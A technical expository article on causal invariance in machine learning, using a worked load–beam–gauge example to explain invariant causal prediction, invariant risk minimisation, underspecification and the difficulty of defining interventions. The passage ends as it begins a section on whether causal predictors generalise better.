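# Stability under intervention as a test of causal structure in learned models for science, engineering and certification

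## What does it mean for a relationship to be stable under intervention?

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to recorded examples, that estimates one quantity (its target) from measurements of others (its inputs). Developers mostly judge such a model by its held-out accuracy, which is how well it predicts data set aside before training. A model can pass this check by using relationships that hold only under the conditions that produced the data. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a model fitted to years of readings could make passable forecasts from the needle alone, but pushing the needle down would not cause a storm.

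A learned relationship is *stable under intervention* if it still holds after someone changes part of the system. A relationship that predicts well in the data at hand but breaks when conditions change is a *dataset-specific correlation*. The distinction may not matter for forecasting under unchanged conditions, but it matters when someone wants to act on the model's output or use the model somewhere new.

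### Mechanisms, settings and interventions

The usual formal language is the structural causal model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, define it as a set of equations, one for each variable:

Zj = fj(direct causes of Zj, εj)

Here fj is a function, and εj is noise, which represents every influence that the model omits. The right-hand side of the equation produces the left, not the other way around. The *mechanism* of a variable is the process that produces it from its direct causes. In the equations, this is the function together with the distribution of the noise.

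A system with only three variables is enough to show most of what follows. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use it as their first example, and with every noise variance set to 1 it reads:

X1 = noise of variance 1
Y = X1 + U
X2 = Y + V

U and V are independent noise terms with mean zero and variance 1. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. For example, X1 could be the load on a beam, Y how far the beam bends, and X2 the reading of a gauge on the beam, each measured from its own average.

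An *intervention* is a change that sets a variable, or alters how it arises, and leaves the other mechanisms of the system as they were. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x by replacing its equation with X = x and keeping every other equation. For example, do(X2 = 5) describes unplugging the gauge and feeding a constant signal into the recorder, while the load and the beam behave as before. The value can also be random. A softer intervention modifies the equation instead of replacing it, as when an ageing gauge becomes noisier. A *setting*, which many papers call an "environment", is one set of conditions under which somebody collected data, such as an experiment, a site or a period.

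### Why direct causes give a stable relationship

When the direct causes of Y take particular values, only the noise in Y's equation can still vary. The distribution of Y given those values therefore depends only on the function and the distribution of the noise. An intervention elsewhere in the system can change how often the direct causes take those values, but it cannot change the distribution of Y when they do.

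Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial, and it is if the premises are granted. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state these premises for linear systems. No intervention may act on Y itself, and Y's noise must be independent of Y's direct causes. The noise is not independent if, for example, unrecorded changes in temperature affect both the load on the beam and the stiffness of the metal.

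The list of direct causes also has to be complete, and indirect causes cannot replace missing direct ones. With the gauge reading X2 as the target instead, the recorded data satisfy X2 = X1 + U + V, so the load X1 predicts the reading with a slope of 1. The load is a cause of the reading, but it acts through bending. Clamping the beam so that it cannot bend stops the reading from following the load at all. The relationship between bending and reading still holds, because bending is the direct cause.

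The distribution of Y given its direct causes stays fixed, but the average size of a predictor's errors can still change. If the beam's response varied more under heavy loads, a shift towards heavy loads would raise the average error without altering any mechanism. In the three-variable example, the noise is the same size everywhere, so the average error of a predictor that uses only the direct cause is also stable.

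### The prediction errors, step by step

The *causal predictor* uses only the direct causes of the target, here X1. Its least-squares slope is the covariance of X1 and Y divided by the variance of X1, which is 1/1 = 1. The prediction is therefore X1, the error is Y − X1 = U, and the mean squared error is 1.

Now give the predictor both inputs. The variances of X1, Y and X2 are 1, 2 and 3, since each step adds noise of variance 1. X1 has covariance 1 with both Y and X2, and X2 has covariance 2 with Y. The least-squares weights a (on X1) and b (on X2) then satisfy

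a + b = 1
a + 3b = 2

so b = 1/2 and a = 1/2, and the predictor is (X1 + X2)/2. Substituting X2 = Y + V and then Y = X1 + U gives a miss of (U − V)/2, with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The gauge reading halves the error. An analyst who only wants to predict bending in this laboratory is right to include it, because the reading carries information about U, the part of the bending that the load does not determine.

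Next, set X2 at random, independently of everything else, with mean zero and its old variance of 3. The equations for X1 and Y are untouched, so the causal predictor still misses by U and its error is still 1. The two-input predictor now misses by

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = X1/2 + U − X2/2

The three terms are independent, so the error is the sum of their variances, 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. Ignoring both inputs and always guessing Y's average gives the same error. The predictor that was more accurate before is now no better than that guess, even though the distribution of each input on its own has not changed.

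Other interventions give other verdicts, which the same substitutions produce.

| Change to the system | Error using X1 only | Error using (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X1 set at random with variance 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of X2's noise doubled to 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X2 set at random with variance 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y's own mechanism changed to Y = 2·X1 + U | 2 | 0.75 |

Intervening on X1 does not change the two-input predictor's error, (U − V)/2, because X1 does not appear in it. A noisier gauge does increase the error, but the causal predictor becomes the more accurate of the two only when the variance of the gauge's noise exceeds 3. If someone replaces the beam with one twice as flexible, which changes Y's own mechanism, the causal predictor does much worse than the two-input predictor, because the gauge reading partly reflects the change and the load does not.

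It makes little sense to call a relationship stable without specifying the interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues allow every modification of the equations for X1 and X2, along with bounded changes in Y's noise. These interventions can set X2 to any value, so any predictor that puts weight on X2 can have an arbitrarily large error, and only the causal predictor has a bounded one. Bühlmann gives the general version for linear models, in which the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over all settings that leave Y's mechanism unchanged. This guarantee concerns the worst case, so a user who expects only mild changes may reasonably prefer a different predictor.

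### From autonomy to invariance

Economists worked out much of this in the 1940s. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked why relationships that fit one stretch of economic data so often fail in the next. He explained this using "autonomy", a term from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. His example was a car on a flat, dry road, where a driver can establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the top speed. This relation has little autonomy because it depends on every working part of the car staying as it is. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because each describes some part of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

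He put the same point in equations. A system with one equation per mechanism can be solved so that each dependent variable becomes a function of the variables given from outside. The solved equations describe the data just as well as the originals. If one original equation is replaced, the other originals still hold by definition, but any or all of the solved equations may fail.

One of Haavelmo's examples concerns interest rates. In a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of money, prices fall when banks charge more than a certain "normal" rate. Suppose that for some years the banks also follow a rule of raising their rate whenever lending exceeds saving. Combining the two relations yields a third, in which prices and the interest rate rise together. The records from those years would fit this third relation, but it holds only while the banks keep to their rule, so it can't be used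 to predict the effects of a different policy. Haavelmo acknowledged that no formal method can identify the autonomous equation. An equation of the same form can be autonomous in one model and not in another, and determining whether it is autonomous requires knowledge or hypotheses about how the world works.

He also called autonomy "a highly relative concept". He considered all the structures that the economy might conceivably have. The more of these structures a relation holds in, the more autonomous it is. The rows of the table above are a very small set of such structures.

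From the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea of replacing one equation into a general calculus, which uses the do notation and graphs with an arrow from each cause to its effect. His book *Causality* (2000) is the standard statement. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward made invariance under intervention the test of whether a generalisation explains, and he stressed that invariance comes in degrees. The rule that a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch fails if the spring is stretched too far, but within its range an engineer can use it to predict the pull when she changes the stretch. A learned relationship therefore need not be a universal law to be causal, but it must hold under some interventions, and someone has to specify which ones.

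### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal the difference

Held-out data come from the same setting as the training data. In the three-variable example, the load and the gauge reading therefore vary together in the held-out rows just as they did in training, and the predictors' errors are 1 and 0.5. Both numbers are correct, and more data would not change them, but they rank the predictors in the wrong order for anyone who plans to set X2.

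There is a deeper difficulty, which a second system brings out. Let all the noise be Gaussian, and run the arrows backwards:

X2 = noise of variance 3
Y = (2/3)·X2 + noise of variance 2/3
X1 = Y/2 + noise of variance 1/2

The variances are again 1, 2 and 3, and the covariances 1, 1 and 2, so this system produces exactly the same distribution of data as the first. Every predictor therefore gets the same held-out score in both. But in the second system X2 is a cause of Y with no causes of its own, so setting it at random with variance 3 changes nothing. The error of (X1 + X2)/2 stays at 0.5, whereas in the first system it rose to 2. No statistic of the recorded data can show whether the error will rise or stay the same. Determining this requires an experiment, data from a second setting, or outside knowledge, such as the fact that gauges do not bend beams. Without any of these, the ambiguity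 can impose a minimum error that more observational data will not reduce.

### Underspecification

In the first system, the predictor with the best held-out score is also the one that breaks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because no sound predictor could have achieved the best score and training was therefore bound to select an unsound one. Their paper is mainly about a different problem, underspecification. A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. One of them may well be sound, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

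A variant of the example shows how this happens. Suppose a fourth variable, X3, equals X1 in every recorded row but has no effect on Y, perhaps because a clerk copies the load into a second column. Any predictor w·X1 + (1 − w)·X3 then has an error of 1, whatever the weight w. If we then set X3 at random with variance 1, the error becomes 1 + 2(1 − w)², which is 1 for a predictor that uses only the true load and 3 for one that uses only the copy. The two columns never differ in the data, so arbitrary details of training, such as the starting values, determine w.

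Genetics has a real example with nearly the same structure, because many neighbouring gene variants occur together so regularly that they are almost interchangeable as data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from British health records, each using a different choice of one variant from each cluster of such variants. All performed about equally well on held-out British data. Their performance varied far more on people outside the British group, and performance on the British data barely predicted it (a rank correlation of 0.135).

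The same problem can arise without redundant inputs. In the standard model of an epidemic, with infection rate β and infectious period D, early case counts grow at the rate β − 1/D and determine only that difference. An infection rate of 0.2 a day with a ten-day infectious period gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with a two-day period. The two curves coincide at first, but about 15 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, compared with about 1.5 per cent in the second. A health officer needs to know β and D separately to predict the effect of shortening the infectious period.

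For large neural networks nobody can list the equally good predictors, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A structural fault shared by all the copies might explain the fall in the average, but it would have hurt them all alike, so the wider spread points to underspecification.

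The effect persists in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training seeds of a speech-recognition model. Their word error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the familiar collection, but by up to 8.57 points on an outside collection. For a model with a language component four times larger, the differences are 0.06 and 2.66 points, though this comparison uses only three seeds, which will usually span a smaller range than six. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

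It is less certain how much of this concerns causes in particular. Pixelating a photograph is close to an intervention because it changes how the pixels are produced without changing the object in the picture. A new collection of recordings, however, may differ from the old one in speakers, microphones and subject matter all at once. The speech result is good evidence that held-out accuracy does not determine a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that a missing causal relationship explains the result.

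### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie explain for general readers in *The Book of Why* (2018). Questions at all three levels have answers in the beam example.

Questions of association concern what one observation indicates about another. For example, how far has the beam bent if the gauge reads 3? The slope of Y on X2 is 2/3, so the best estimate is 2. Recorded data are enough to answer such questions, and association is the only level that held-out accuracy measures.

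Questions about intervention concern what happens if somebody acts on a system. If a technician forces the gauge to read 3, the expected bend in the beam is 0, its average, because the gauge has no effect on the beam. In the reversed system, where the gauge moves the beam, the expected bend would be 2, even though both systems produce identical records.

Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened. Suppose a beam carried a load of 1, bent by 2 and gave a reading of 3. How far would it have bent with a load of 0? These values imply that the noise U was 1 on that occasion, so this beam would have bent by 1, although beams with a load of 0 bend by 0 on average. This answer requires the equation for Y, the value of the noise in the individual case, and the assumption that the noise would have been the same under the other load.

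Stability under intervention belongs to the second level. Peters and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from counterfactuals, which would require knowing how a single unit's noise in one setting relates to its noise in another. Nobody can observe that relationship, because each unit occurs in only one setting. Their method does not require this knowledge.

### The claim for science and engineering

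In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) consider learned models in scientific discovery, in the optimisation of designs and controls, and in certification, the process of establishing that a system is safe to deploy. They argue that the deciding factor in all three is whether the model has captured relationships that are stable under intervention, rather than whether it performs well. In their view, this determines whether a learned law describes a general physical mechanism or a correlation specific to the dataset, whether an optimised intervention improves the real system robustly or merely exploits a narrow range of conditions, and whether people can anticipate failures, diagnose them and attribute them to a cause.

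The beam example gives the claim some support. An engineer who wanted more bending and trusted (X1 + X2)/2 could raise the predicted value by 1 by forcing the gauge up by 2, and the beam would not move. But the article is a Perspective, which argues a position and reports no new experiment, so its claims need separate evidence. The claim about attribution looks the hardest to establish through stability under intervention. What caused a particular failure is a counterfactual question, and a relationship can be stable under every intervention of interest without determining what would have happened in that one case.

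## How can stability be tested with data from several settings?

Data from a single setting cannot show which relationships are stable. A second setting often helps, because relationships that depended on whatever changed will usually look different in the new data. Bühlmann notes that Haavelmo had already inferred invariance from causes, but that inferring causes from invariance received no attention until recently. He suggests that this changed because large modern datasets make invariance much easier to check.

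The reverse step, inferring causes from stability, is harder because a relationship that has nothing to do with the causes of Y can also stay the same, particularly if the settings differ very little.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the reverse step into a procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. The analyst needs records of the target Y and the candidate inputs from at least two settings. She also chooses a significance level α, often 0.05, which is the highest probability she will accept of rejecting a true hypothesis. She then does the following:

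1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in all settings.
2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject this hypothesis.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every subset kept, which is the intersection of those subsets.

For the empty set, the hypothesis is simply that Y has the same distribution everywhere.

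Peters and colleagues offer two tests for linear models. The first fits a regression to all but one of the settings, then checks whether its errors on the remaining setting are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster but more approximate, fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each setting.

The number of subsets doubles with every additional input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. Analysts therefore usually screen the inputs with an ordinary regression first or assume that Y has only a few direct causes.

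### The procedure on the three-variable example

Setting A is the original system, in which the load X1 causes the bending Y, and Y causes the gauge reading X2. In setting B, somebody sets X2 at random with variance 3. In setting C, the load has a variance of 4 instead of 1. If all the noise is Gaussian, the regression weights and the error variance completely describe the distribution of Y given a set of inputs, so the analyst needs to compare only these.

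| Inputs | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 |
| X1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 |
| X2 | Weight 2/3, error 2/3 | Weight 0, error 2 | Weight 5/6, error 5/6 |
| X1 and X2 | Weights 1/2 and 1/2, error 0.5 | Weights 1 and 0, error 1 | Weights 1/2 and 1/2, error 0.5 |

Suppose the analyst has data from settings A and B. The empty set passes, because changes to the gauge cannot affect the bending, and {X1} also passes. The two sets have no member in common, so she reports nothing, even though B was a good experiment.

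With A and C, the empty set fails because a more variable load makes the bending more variable. {X2} fails too. {X1} passes, but so does {X1, X2}, because neither setting interfered with the gauge. The gauge reading is not a cause of bending, but the data from A and C contain no sign that a predictor using it would ever stop working. The intersection of the passing sets is still {X1}, so the analyst correctly reports the load.

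With all three settings, only {X1} passes.

Passing the test therefore does not make a set causal. Bühlmann distinguishes the settings in the data from the usually much larger collection in which somebody may want to use the model. An analyst might have data from ten countries and want predictions for all the others, but the test covers only those ten. The two-input predictor is stable across A and C but breaks in B.

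### Why the report contains only direct causes

Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported input is a direct cause of Y. The true set of direct causes satisfies the hypothesis, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever the test keeps this set, the intersection of all the sets it keeps contains only direct causes.

If the test keeps a set it should have rejected, the intersection can only shrink, so the analyst may miss a cause. The analyst can report a false cause only if the test rejects the true set. With settings A and C, for example, wrongly rejecting {X1} would leave {X1, X2} as the only surviving set, and the analyst would report that the gauge reading causes bending. Since the guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, it needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

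The guarantee holds for any choice of settings, even an uninformative one. In the linear Gaussian case, if the settings are identical, every set passes and the analyst reports nothing.

She needs to assume that no setting changes Y's mechanism and that Y's noise is independent of its direct causes, because these two premises make direct causes stable. She doesn't have to know which variables changed between settings, or how. Y may have unrecorded causes, as long as they are unrelated to the recorded ones and behave the same way in every setting. The statistical test must also be valid for the data, and the two tests above require linear relationships.

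The analyst may also split a single dataset into "settings" using a recorded variable, provided that Y does not affect that variable. Suppose she divides the rows of setting A according to whether the gauge reads above or below zero. Among beams with a load of 0, the average bend is then about +0.56 in one half and −0.56 in the other, although all the beams are the same. The true set {X1} fails the stability test because of how she sorted the rows.

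Peters and colleagues used data on 4,739 American pupils to ask which of 13 attributes cause a pupil to complete a degree. They compared pupils who lived closer than ten miles to a four-year college with those who lived further away. This split is legitimate because distance is settled before the degree, so the degree cannot affect it. The split was not very informative, and 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes passed the stability test. Two attributes, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree, still had clear effects in every set that passed. Nobody can check this answer by experiment, and Peters and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

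If the assumptions fail, the test usually identifies no causes. Suppose one of the two settings is A and the other uses a beam twice as flexible, so that Y = 2·X1 + U. All four sets in the table then fail, so the analyst makes no claim. A wrong set can also pass while the true set fails. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the variables reported in that case would still all be direct or indirect causes of Y, not its effects.

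Hidden common causes make the problem harder. If unmeasured temperature changes affect both the load and the stiffness of the beam, an ordinary regression no longer recovers the causal weight. The analyst can instead search for weights that give the errors the same distribution in every setting, without requiring the errors to be independent of the inputs. The guarantee still holds, but in general the search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

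### Which settings are informative?

The *power* of the procedure, its ability to find the causes that are there, depends partly on the amount of data. With 20 rows from each of A and C, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference between variances of 2 and 5 only about half the time. Whenever it missed the difference, it would fail to reject the empty set, and the procedure would report no causes. If the load in C had a variance of 1.2 instead of 4, the analyst would need more than 3,000 rows from each setting for a good chance of detecting the difference.

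The choice of intervention matters just as much. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, prove three rules about the sets that remain stable because of the structure of the system, and together these rules explain the table:

- If an intervention acts directly on a direct cause of Y, every stable set contains that cause. This is why X1 appears in both of the sets that pass with A and C.
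- If an intervention acts directly on a direct effect of Y, no stable set contains that effect or anything it affects. This is why X2 disappears with A and B.
- The empty set is stable exactly when no intervention acts on a direct or indirect cause of Y. This is why the analyst learns nothing she can report from A and B.

An experimenter can use these rules to choose the next experiment. Gamella and Heinze-Deml also show that every direct cause of Y belongs to at least half of the stable sets. After A and B, X1 belongs to one of the two surviving sets and X2 to neither, so she should intervene on X1, which gives her a setting such as C. She never needs to retest a rejected set, because new data cannot restore an invariance that has failed. Across a large range of simulated conditions, Gamella and Heinze-Deml found the causes faster by choosing experiments this way than by choosing them at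 random.

Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the procedure finds every direct cause of Y, given enough data. For linear Gaussian systems, intervening separately on each variable other than Y is enough if each intervention either fixes the variable at a value other than its usual mean or changes the variance of its noise. For some structures, a single intervention is enough.

The proviso about the mean is necessary. Suppose Y = P + Q + noise and Q = −P + further noise, where P and the further noise have the same distribution, with mean zero. P then cancels out of Y, so holding P at 0 does not change the distribution of Y. Holding Q at 0 gives Y = P + noise, which also has the same distribution as before, because P is distributed like the further noise it replaces. The empty set therefore passes the test even after interventions on each cause separately.

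In simulations, invariant causal prediction limited false reports but was often less likely than other methods to recover the exact set of causes. Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each of 100 random linear systems and compared the procedure with six alternatives. It kept the rate of false reports at or below 5 per cent, whereas every alternative had a rate of 40 per cent or more in some systems. But LiNGAM, an alternative that relies on non-Gaussian noise, was the most likely to recover exactly the right set of causes in 54 of the 100 systems, while invariant causal prediction was the most likely in 23. Users who care more about recovering the exact set than about avoiding false reports may prefer one of the alternatives.

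### A trial on yeast genes

The main test of the procedure on real data used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one setting and the pooled deletion strains as the other.

For each target gene, a screening step first picked ten candidate causes. The procedure then tested sets of up to three candidates, leaving out any strain in which the target itself had been deleted. The researchers divided the deletion strains into three groups, using two to find the causes and the third to check them. For example, if the procedure named gene 5954 as a cause of gene 4710, they looked at the activity of gene 4710 in the strain without gene 5954. That strain was not used to find the pair. They counted the pair as correct if the activity fell in the highest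 or lowest 1 per cent of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2 per cent of random pairs pass this check.

The procedure named eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would get five or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. Four other methods, including simple correlation, each had one or two correct pairs among their eight strongest candidates.

Eight pairs is very few for 6,170 genes, and the result is sensitive to one choice. The researchers ignored a target gene unless at least one set of inputs fitted its data reasonably well. When they relaxed this requirement, the procedure selected 21 pairs, and only nine were correct, although this is still far better than chance.

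Two errors in eight are also more than the guarantee allows, since the researchers had set the significance level so that the chance of even one false cause would be about 1 per cent if all the assumptions held. They suggest several explanations, including nonlinear relationships, hidden causes and deletions that disturbed other parts of the network. The check itself may be partly at fault, because it relies on a single measurement of each strain. It is also lenient in counting an indirect cause as correct. The experiment is good evidence that invariance helps to identify causes in a real system, but it gives much less support to the exact error rate.

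### Learned features

Invariant causal prediction needs inputs that are already measured and named. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and no single pixel causes the label. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable features and test their stability at the same time. A neural network turns the raw input into features, and a final layer turns the features into a prediction. The network is trained to find the most accurate features for which the same final layer is the best possible in every setting.

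Imposing this condition exactly takes too much computation, so the practical version uses a penalty. For each setting, the penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the error. In setting A, no constant reduces the error of the predictor (X1 + X2)/2. In setting B, multiplying its predictions by 1/2 reduces the error most, so training on A and B penalises it. No constant reduces the error of the causal predictor X1 in either setting.

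Arjovsky and colleagues tried invariant risk minimisation on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit could predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time. The colour matched the label in 80 per cent of the images in one training setting and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test setting. An ordinarily trained network relied on the colour and had a test accuracy of about 17 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for a network trained with invariant risk minimisation.

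The three-variable example shows how the two approaches differ. With A and B, the only linear predictors that satisfy the condition are X1 and the constant guess of zero. Invariant risk minimisation selects X1 because it is more accurate, while invariant causal prediction reports nothing. Invariant risk minimisation does worse with A and C, where both X1 and (X1 + X2)/2 satisfy the condition. It selects the second because its error is 0.5 instead of 1. Invariant causal prediction leaves out the gauge because it reports only the variables shared by all the sets that pass. The risk with invariant risk minimisation is that the most accurate predictor that satisfies the condition is also the most likely to contain a dataset-specific correlation.

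Learned features also create a difficulty that subsets of inputs do not, because a combination of unstable inputs can be stable. Suppose the beam has two gauges, whose noise variances are 1 and 3 in one setting and 3 and 1 in the other, where the load also varies more. No set of inputs that includes a gauge is stable, so invariant causal prediction reports X1 alone. But the average of the two readings has a noise variance of (1 + 3)/4 = 1 in both settings. If a network learns this average, the feature satisfies the condition exactly. Predicting from the average and the load together halves the error, but the average becomes useless if someone unplugs the gauges.

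Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind. In their linear model, the method is guaranteed to discard the non-causal features only if there are more settings than such features. The example has two of each, so it does not meet this condition. Images may contain very many non-causal features, and few datasets come from more than a handful of settings. For nonlinear models, they show that the method can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data, in which case the method is not needed.

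In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) criticize the practical version in particular, because it checks only a single multiplying constant. This is a much weaker test than checking the whole relationship between the features and the target. They construct very simple problems, close to the ones that motivated the method, in which a predictor passes the weak test without being invariant. The method can then do worse in a new setting than ordinary training. These failures occur even with unlimited data. A low penalty in training is therefore poor evidence that a network has found stable features, though these results don't show that learning them is impossible. Whether such methods improve accuracy in new domains is a separate, empirical question.

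### When does an action count as an intervention?

All these tests assume that someone can tell which changes are interventions on which variables. The definition of an intervention is easy to apply to equations, but in a laboratory someone has to decide whether a change left the other mechanisms unaffected.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that the natural way of deciding is circular. They begin with a dialogue about two quantities with the same joint distribution as the load and the bending, so it can be retold using the beam. Sofia believes that the load causes the bending. She tells Omar to fix the bending at 5 and predicts that the load will vary as before, with mean 0 and variance 1. On his first attempt the bending still varies, so she says he has not carried out the intervention. On his second attempt the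 bending is 5 but the load is stuck at 1, so she says he has interfered with the load as well. On his third attempt the results match her prediction, and she declares that she was right.

Sofia accepted an action as the intended intervention only when its result agreed with her model. A rival who believes that the bending causes the load could do the same. Under his model, fixing the bending at 5 should give loads that average 2.5. When the load does not change, he can say that Omar must have acted on the load too.

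Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise by separating actions from interventions. An *action* is something a person does that produces a distribution of the measured quantities. An *interpretation* is a rule for which actions count as which interventions in a model. A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are correct for every action that counts as an intervention.

The natural interpretation of "intervention" follows the mathematical definition. An action counts as an intervention on X if X then behaves as specified, every other variable depends on its direct causes as the model states, and no new dependence appears. But these conditions hold exactly when the result matches the model's prediction. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the original data is therefore valid, even one with all its arrows reversed, and no experiment can refute any of them.

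### The impossibility result

One might hope to repair the natural interpretation with a small change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no interpretation can escape the circle while meeting four requirements that all look reasonable:

- **Matching behaviour:** if an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **One prediction:** an action never counts as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
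- **Independence from the list:** whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **No new dependence:** an action that creates dependences which the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Suppose that an action changes the distribution of the data and counts as some intervention d. Because the action creates no new dependence, the graph can accommodate its result, so some intervention b reproduces that result exactly, though b may be very contrived and alter every mechanism at once. If b is added to the list of interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by matching behaviour and still counts as d by independence from the list. The model must then predict the same result for d as for b, by the requirement of one prediction. The prediction for b is correct, so the prediction for d is also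 correct, whatever the action was.

Anyone who wants a causal model that experiments can refute must therefore give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five ways to do this.

| When an action counts as an intervention | Requirement given up | What can refute the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it cuts the chosen variables off from their causes completely | Matching behaviour | An action that cuts some variables off and merely alters how others respond |
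| If the chosen variable changes as specified, even if other mechanisms change too | One prediction | An action that changes several mechanisms at once |
| Only if it is the simplest action that changes the chosen variable as specified | Matching behaviour and one prediction | A simplest action whose effect the model gets wrong |
| If it matches a prediction exactly or, failing that, if the intervention is the first suitable one on a ranked list | Independence from the list | An action that matches no listed prediction exactly |
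| If the other variables keep their relationships to their direct causes, even if new dependences appear | No new dependence | An action that creates such a dependence, when the graph has an arrow missing |

In their cholesterol example, heart disease equals twice the LDL cholesterol, minus the HDL cholesterol, plus noise, and LDL and HDL vary independently with variance 1. A researcher who records only total cholesterol will find that disease rises by 1/2 for each extra unit, and may conclude that total cholesterol causes disease at this rate. But if somebody raises the total by 1 by raising LDL alone, disease rises by 2. If this action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol because it changed the total as specified, the model is wrong. Under the circular interpretation, the model still holds, because the only actions that count as interventions on the total are those that raise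 LDL and HDL by equal amounts, and these do raise disease at the predicted rate.

The stricter interpretations also have a drawback. Almost any real action changes more than one thing, so counting every such action as a fair test would refute many useful models. This is why we consider only the simplest actions. If a study pays people to smoke for a week and they take up exercise to compensate, few researchers would treat the result as the effect of smoking.

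Simplicity, however, needs a definition. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a player who can go to any of three positions on the left, two of which win. A model predicts that going left wins two times out of three. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to choose one of the three positions at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest position, which always loses.

Experimental scientists mostly avoid the problem by fixing their protocols in advance, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge. In the yeast study, for example, a deletion counted as successful if the activity of the deleted gene itself fell outside its normal range, and 38 of the 1,479 deletions failed this test. The rule did not refer to the target gene, so a deletion could count as an intervention and still refute the predicted effect.

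Invariant causal prediction requires less of the analyst, because she doesn't have to say which variable each setting changed. But she does have to rule out changes to the mechanism of Y, which allows the same evasion as before. If her preferred set fails, she can say that one of the settings must have acted on Y. Peters and colleagues describe a version of the test that tolerates a limited number of such settings and doesn't require her to identify them. She has to fix the limit before seeing the results, and it has to be small, because every set passes if there are three settings and two exceptions are allowed.

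The problem is more serious when a network has learned the variables, since there may be no protocol for changing a learned feature and nothing else. Jørgensen and colleagues show that even a method that provably recovers the underlying variables from its training settings can give a model that fails for other actions. They also mention attempts to make a language model more honest. Developers could use several training procedures for this, and no convention settles whether these are the same intervention. Nobody can test a claim that honesty affects the model's behaviour until someone specifies which procedures count and what else they are allowed to change.

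## Do predictors built only on causes work better in new conditions?

Models given only the direct causes of their target have a poor record on real data in new conditions, though developers might reasonably expect them to do well because the relationship between a target and its direct causes is stable. An early warning came from research on training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image collections, each gathered in several settings. Ordinary training, which pools the settings and minimises the average error, did as well as the methods designed for new settings when it was implemented carefully. The comparison left open whether a developer who already knows the causes could do better by giving the model only those.

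### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). The tasks use tables of data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each covering several settings. In one task, a model predicts whether an employed adult in New England earns at least $56,000 a year after learning from the other regions of the United States. In another, it predicts unemployment among people without a high-school diploma after learning from people with more education.

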